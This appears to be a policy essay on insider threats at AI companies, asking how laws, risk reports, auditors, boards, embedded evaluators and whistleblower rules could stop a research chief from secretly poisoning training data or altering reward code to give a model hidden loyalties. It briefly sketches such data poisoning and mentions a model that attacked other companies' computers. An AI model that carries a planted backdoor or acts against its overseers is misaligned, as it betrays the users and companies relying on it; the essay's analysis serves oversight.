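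Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards. The next report, due by February 2027, should therefore show whether Anthropic thinks its controls would stop its own chief executive.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which presumably includes secret loyalties, as low. The public version covers this claim in less than a page, in a chapter of more than 60 pages that is mostly about unintended misalignment.

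Outside reviewers have also concentrated on the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

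Anthropic must also share the unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July it had promised to share them with all staff with regular clearance, but it decided that some information was too sensitive. Some of the remaining readers may still know enough to object if a report overstates the controls on research leads.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards to be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". In principle, this covers a research lead as well as a hacker. The guide also quotes Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), which suggests precautions for important internal uses where a model might undermine human control. Some of these precautions, such as monitoring, might also catch a disloyal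 employee, though they are meant for risks from the model.

Meta and xAI were among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. The commitments leave each company to decide how to handle a researcher who can alter the model being assessed. xAI has the most obvious reason to address this, since it has already blamed staff for two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions.

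### State and European law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly the same text, require developers of the largest models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. The plan must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The requirement covers tampering as well as theft and makes no exception for senior staff.

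Neither law sets a minimum standard. A company has to describe its safeguards and follow that description, so it could comply by accurately describing weak ones. It's also unclear whether poisoning the training data counts as modifying the weights. If Ana adds 250 poisoned documents before a run starts, the authorised training program makes all the changes to the weights.

Regulators may not hear about tampering either. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But unauthorised modification of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that caught Ana before release would probably not have to report her tampering to anyone.

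The European Union's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, including theft and sabotage carried out by AI models themselves. They must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office, which can then judge them against a stated goal that the American laws lack. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

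### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

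The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The standards could require a second person to approve changes to a release model, or cover only dangerous behaviour by AI systems.

Even good auditors might miss a dishonest research lead. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

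The table compares the rules and plans that deal with insiders in most detail.

| Source | Theft covered | Tampering covered | Senior staff covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 security standard, as amended in 2025 | Only by staff without access to systems that process weights | No | Not if they have such access | Not specific to insiders |
| Anthropic's own plans, 2026 | Yes, through logs and security research | Yes, through searches of training logs | Not mentioned separately | At least one outside reviewer of its risk reports |
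| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the chief executive | Ideally, third parties judge each company's argument |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company must describe its protections | The same, for changes to unreleased weights | Yes, as "internal parties" | No audit required |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, including sabotage by models | Not mentioned separately | The AI Office receives a description of security measures |
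| White House accord | Depends on the coming standards | Depends on the coming standards | Depends on the coming standards | Outside auditors by December 31, 2026 |

Neither Anthropic's current policy nor the two state laws mention separation of duties. The policy's nearest equivalents are code review and internal compartments, which appear in its recommendations on dangerous AI systems. Anthropic's 2024 plans to require several people to authorise access to model weights came closer, but their purpose was to prevent theft. A company could meet all these commitments and still let one person change the reward code, test the result and approve the release.

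### What regulators might ask for

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an April 2026 guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a standard report that would satisfy both the American and European rules. Companies would provide evidence about insiders' means, motive and opportunity.

Evidence about means would show how much more an insider could do with an internal model than with a public one, for example in making a biological weapon. For motive, the company would describe its background checks and list security violations. The section on opportunity would cover monitoring, requirements for several people to approve sensitive operations, and tests that simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

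The most useful request is for the approximate number of people at each level of access: those who can use an internal model, fine-tune it (train it further) or reach its weights. With these figures every three months, a regulator could see whether access was spreading, which the NSA couldn't do after Snowden. The report should also count the people who can edit training data, reward code and evaluations. According to the guide, a rogue employee could corrupt all three, but its list of access levels doesn't include the ability to edit them.

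The evidence about means is also of little use for judging the risk of tampering. If an internal model is no better than public ones at designing weapons, an insider gains little by misusing it, but Ana could still give it a secret loyalty before the company releases it to millions of people.

The guide recommends putting the evidence on insiders in a confidential annex, because details of vetting, monitoring and access rules could help a malicious employee avoid them. Companies rarely publish the results of tests in which hired hackers attack their systems, for the same reason. This is a good reason to hide what triggers an alert but a weaker reason to hide staff counts, since a thief learns almost nothing from knowing that 12 people can change a release model. Publishing a few such counts would let outsiders compare companies without relying entirely on a regulator that may lack the staff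 to assess the annex.

### When tampering is a crime

American criminal law covers theft more clearly than tampering. Under the Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret can bring up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. A research lead who secretly copied an algorithm for a competitor could face this charge even if the job required reading the algorithm every day.

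The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends mainly on what a person had permission to do. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law doesn't cover people who merely use their access for a bad purpose.

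The same law separately forbids intentionally damaging data or programs without authorisation, and this can apply to employees with wide access. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an administrator who deleted his employer's files and backups before quitting, even though his job sometimes involved deleting files. A research lead who deliberately wrecked a training run could probably face the same charge.

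A subtle change to a model would be harder to prosecute. Ana's job is to change how the model behaves, and she could describe a slanted dataset as an honest attempt to improve it. Prosecutors would have to show that she caused damage she knew she had no permission to cause. If a written company rule required Ben's approval for all release data and the log showed that Ana had secretly avoided getting it, she could hardly argue that she thought the change was allowed.

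In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on September 30. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The complaint alleges that cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

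Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* that the OpenAI engineer faces up to five years in prison and is presumed innocent unless convicted. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's security staff later found a second recorder in his bag. Lacsina writes in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* that OpenAI told the FBI about the discovery and dismissed him.

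DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers see the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Those controls would help against many thefts, but the engineer accused of bugging the meetings already had no permission to hear them. If the allegations are true, OpenAI caught him because someone found a physical device. A research lead could have been invited to the same meetings and would not need a device to alter a model.

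## Who can check founders and research chiefs who can overrule the controls?

OpenAI's security staff could look for whoever planted a recorder, and the company could dismiss the engineer it suspected. Both would have been much harder if the suspect had been the chief executive. Auditors call this problem management override, in which senior managers use their authority to bypass controls that everyone else must follow.

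ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, requires auditors to treat management override of controls as a significant risk at every organisation, however honest its managers seem. Managers can grant themselves an exception or order staff to change a record, and an auditor can't predict which they will do. So auditors must always test unusual and last-minute entries in the accounts, check whether managers' estimates are biased in the same direction, and ask why the company made any large deal outside its normal business.

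A reviewer could do much the same at an AI company. The reviewer should look closely at changes to the data or test scores in the last days before a release, and at large training jobs that are not in any plan. They could also go through a year of decisions about pass marks and excluded tests to see whether all of them favoured release.

### When the checker works for the person being checked

WorldCom, an American telephone company, shows how a senior executive can override controls. In 2001 and early 2002, its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had accountants record ordinary running costs as investments, which made the company look more profitable. Some of them objected and considered resigning, but made the entries anyway. The head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, also answered to Sullivan for most purposes. When her team found the entries, he asked her to postpone the audit. She went to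 the head of the board's audit committee instead, and the board dismissed Sullivan within weeks. The false entries known at that point totaled $3.8 billion.

Suppose Farah is research chief at the imaginary AI company, and Ana, Ben, Chen and Dina work for her. She wants to change the reward code, and Ben refuses to approve it. Farah can ask a more willing colleague to approve it, call the change an experiment, or rewrite the approval rule, since she is responsible for research procedures. Each could look like normal management in the log. If the person who reads the log also works for Farah, a complaint from Ben may go no further.

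Companies usually guard against executives overriding controls with a board committee of directors who don't work for the company. The committee hires the outside auditor, and under good practice it also controls the internal auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal. US law requires listed companies to have such a committee, so Anthropic has needed one since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. But the law covers only financial accounts. If Farah inflated the company's revenue, she would face an independent committee and an outside auditor, but neither would review a change she made to the reward code.

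An AI company could have whoever keeps the training logs and access lists report to a board committee. Most directors couldn't judge whether a new reward rule is scientifically sound, but they could find out who approved it, whether that person was free to refuse, and whether anyone had changed the approval rule that week.

### Leading research and overseeing safety

In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out its safety policy. Kaplan, a co-founder, was already chief science officer, and he still held that post in December 2026. He took over the safety role from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who had been chief technology officer.

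Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. The officer also received anonymous staff reports about breaches of the policy, but the policy called for a way to send reports about the officer's own conduct to the board.

A research chief with the authority to judge whether a model is safe also has reasons to want it released. A reasonable argument for combining the research and safety jobs is that a research chief understands the models and can make a team stop work, while a separate safety officer might lack that knowledge or influence. The company could keep most of this benefit by having the research chief recommend a decision and someone outside research confirm it.

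When OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the committee would review. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it independent and gave it the power to delay releases.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Even a board with full legal authority may be unable to remove a leader. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and co-lead of the company's research on controlling future AI.

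Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

If almost all the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to run it. This is a form of key-person dependence, though it had little to do with Altman's technical knowledge. Besides loyalty, many employees had a financial motive, because they hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

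The crisis is weaker evidence about how staff would respond to tampering. The directors gave employees almost no explanation for the dismissal, and a law firm's later review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Employees might have sided with a board that could show them a log of secret changes to a model.

A board also has milder options than dismissal. It could suspend Farah's permission to change the release model while someone investigates but let her keep her job, salary and team, and few people would resign over that.

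### The share that seven people hold

Anthropic's founders have formal protection that Altman lacked. The company's October 2026 filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders, including Kaplan and chief executive Dario Amodei, belong to Founder LLC. It holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote, as Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

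A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board independently of that vote, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On paper, the directors it elects could therefore dismiss Amodei or Kaplan against the other founders' wishes.

However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic's employees might therefore be able to help the founders with their votes, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their leader back. The Trust's independence could matter most if the founders disagreed with each other or if employees turned against them.

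The founders lose their special vote once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg. Five of the seven would have to leave first. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks it is good for corporate governance rather than AI safety. Trustees could strengthen the check now by choosing at least one director who can question the research chief on technical matters.

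### Evaluators with desks in the building

Both companies have recently given outsiders access. In September 2026 Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

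*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information but can't veto its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including its partial disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

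Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's access, but the point about revocable authority still applies.

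A company that can end an outside evaluator's access can influence the evaluator without ending it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The pilot relied on good relationships with the companies, so METR gave them the option of leaving quietly.

In November OpenAI announced four assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

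| Assessor | Team and time | Subject | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risks from models, and the company's safety practices | It can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to escape human control | It can request redactions, and must confirm some information from staff before Apollo publishes it |
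| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | It agrees the access and which run METR examines |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It decides on access, approves Transluce's staff and can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Its researchers are the main audience for the findings |

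OpenAI can also request delays before its assessors publish. Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce doesn't describe its own access as employee-level either.

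The assessors at OpenAI are there to study models, tests and monitoring, not the conduct of senior staff. Amodei's promise for Anthropic goes further, because checking whether the company follows its safety practices could include checking whether Kaplan does. But the promise doesn't mention senior staff, and METR's published work so far mainly covers what the models can do and how risky they are.

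An assessor could still discover tampering. OpenAI plans to give Apollo records of interventions in training, which might include changes that a research lead made by hand. How Apollo learned of the tampering would affect what it could publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work, including those on using conversations with staff. If an engineer told Apollo that the research chief had skipped a review, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could reveal the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

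The rule protects people from rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm an accusation against one of its leaders. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, assessors can take disagreements directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. This is a better route for complaints about an executive because the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, rather than to the company's management.

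Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, whereas financial auditors can compare accounts with settled rules. Cotra is mainly concerned with whether humans might lose control of AI, which is very hard to measure. A claim about access can be much simpler. If a company states that nobody changed the release model's reward code last quarter without approval from outside the research chief's team, an assessor can compare the approvals with the log. The companies could request this check from the auditors that the White House accord requires them to hire by the end of December.

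### Reporting the boss

Ben may know about a change that neither a director nor an assessor has noticed. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They may withhold a report from anyone accused in it, so the company need not send Farah a complaint about herself.

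The protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes Chen, who tests models, but might not include Ben. The law counts a danger as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If Ben reported that Farah had made the model favour a friend's company, he would probably need to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting something illegal. But as the *Van Buren* ruling shows, misusing one's access isn't always clearly illegal.

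These laws also focus on reports to the authorities or within the company, not on talking to a private evaluator such as METR. Talking to such an evaluator became part of a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to an early report, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI later said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what the researchers had done.

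The researchers disagreed in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

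Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI's invitation to METR didn't necessarily entitle Korbak to share everything he knew, and a company with valuable secrets must be able to enforce its rules. But a vague accusation of mishandling information would be a convenient way to remove a critic. Someone independent would have to compare what the researchers shared with the rules and with what OpenAI had asked them to do. The Safety and Security Committee would be an obvious choice.

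The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about them had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, an engineer who doesn't know exactly what went wrong may now tell an assessor as little as possible. OpenAI could reassure staff by giving them a written list of what they may discuss with assessors and promising that nobody on the research chief's team will handle disputes about the list.

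### Should founders keep a free hand?

One argument for leaving founders wide discretion is that they can act quickly. If a model starts attacking other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, somebody has to act before a committee can meet, and a research chief who needs permission might lose hours.

But most emergencies call for stopping something, so Farah could be allowed to pause a run or withdraw a model on her own while still needing a second person to release a changed one. If she had to change something at once, such as the system prompt of a public model that had begun giving dangerous advice, she could use emergency access, as long as someone outside her team reviewed the change afterward.

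Another argument is that strong founders can resist outsiders who want to use the company for their own ends. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic planned the extra votes partly to protect its leaders from shareholder pressure. The concern is realistic because some new shareholders have other interests in the company. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Google bought about $10 billion. Without the founders' share of the votes, investors like these might one day press Anthropic to release models sooner or spend less on safety.

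*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research, but points out that it gives a small group authority over safety decisions for years. Protection from outsiders also does little to stop a founder who tries to seize power.

Founders can hold a majority of the votes without unchecked access to the model. A rule that two people must approve changes to the reward code would give Broadcom no influence over Anthropic, provided both people work for Anthropic. The rule could even make capture harder. A foreign government or a blackmailer has a good reason to threaten Farah if she can change a model alone, but under the rule they would have to find and threaten a second person as well.

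Founders' supporters can also point to November 2023, when outside directors brought OpenAI close to collapse within a few days. That is a good reason to be careful about letting directors dismiss a chief executive suddenly and without explanation, but a weaker objection to a committee that mostly reads logs, protects the people who keep them, and can suspend one person's write access for a few weeks.
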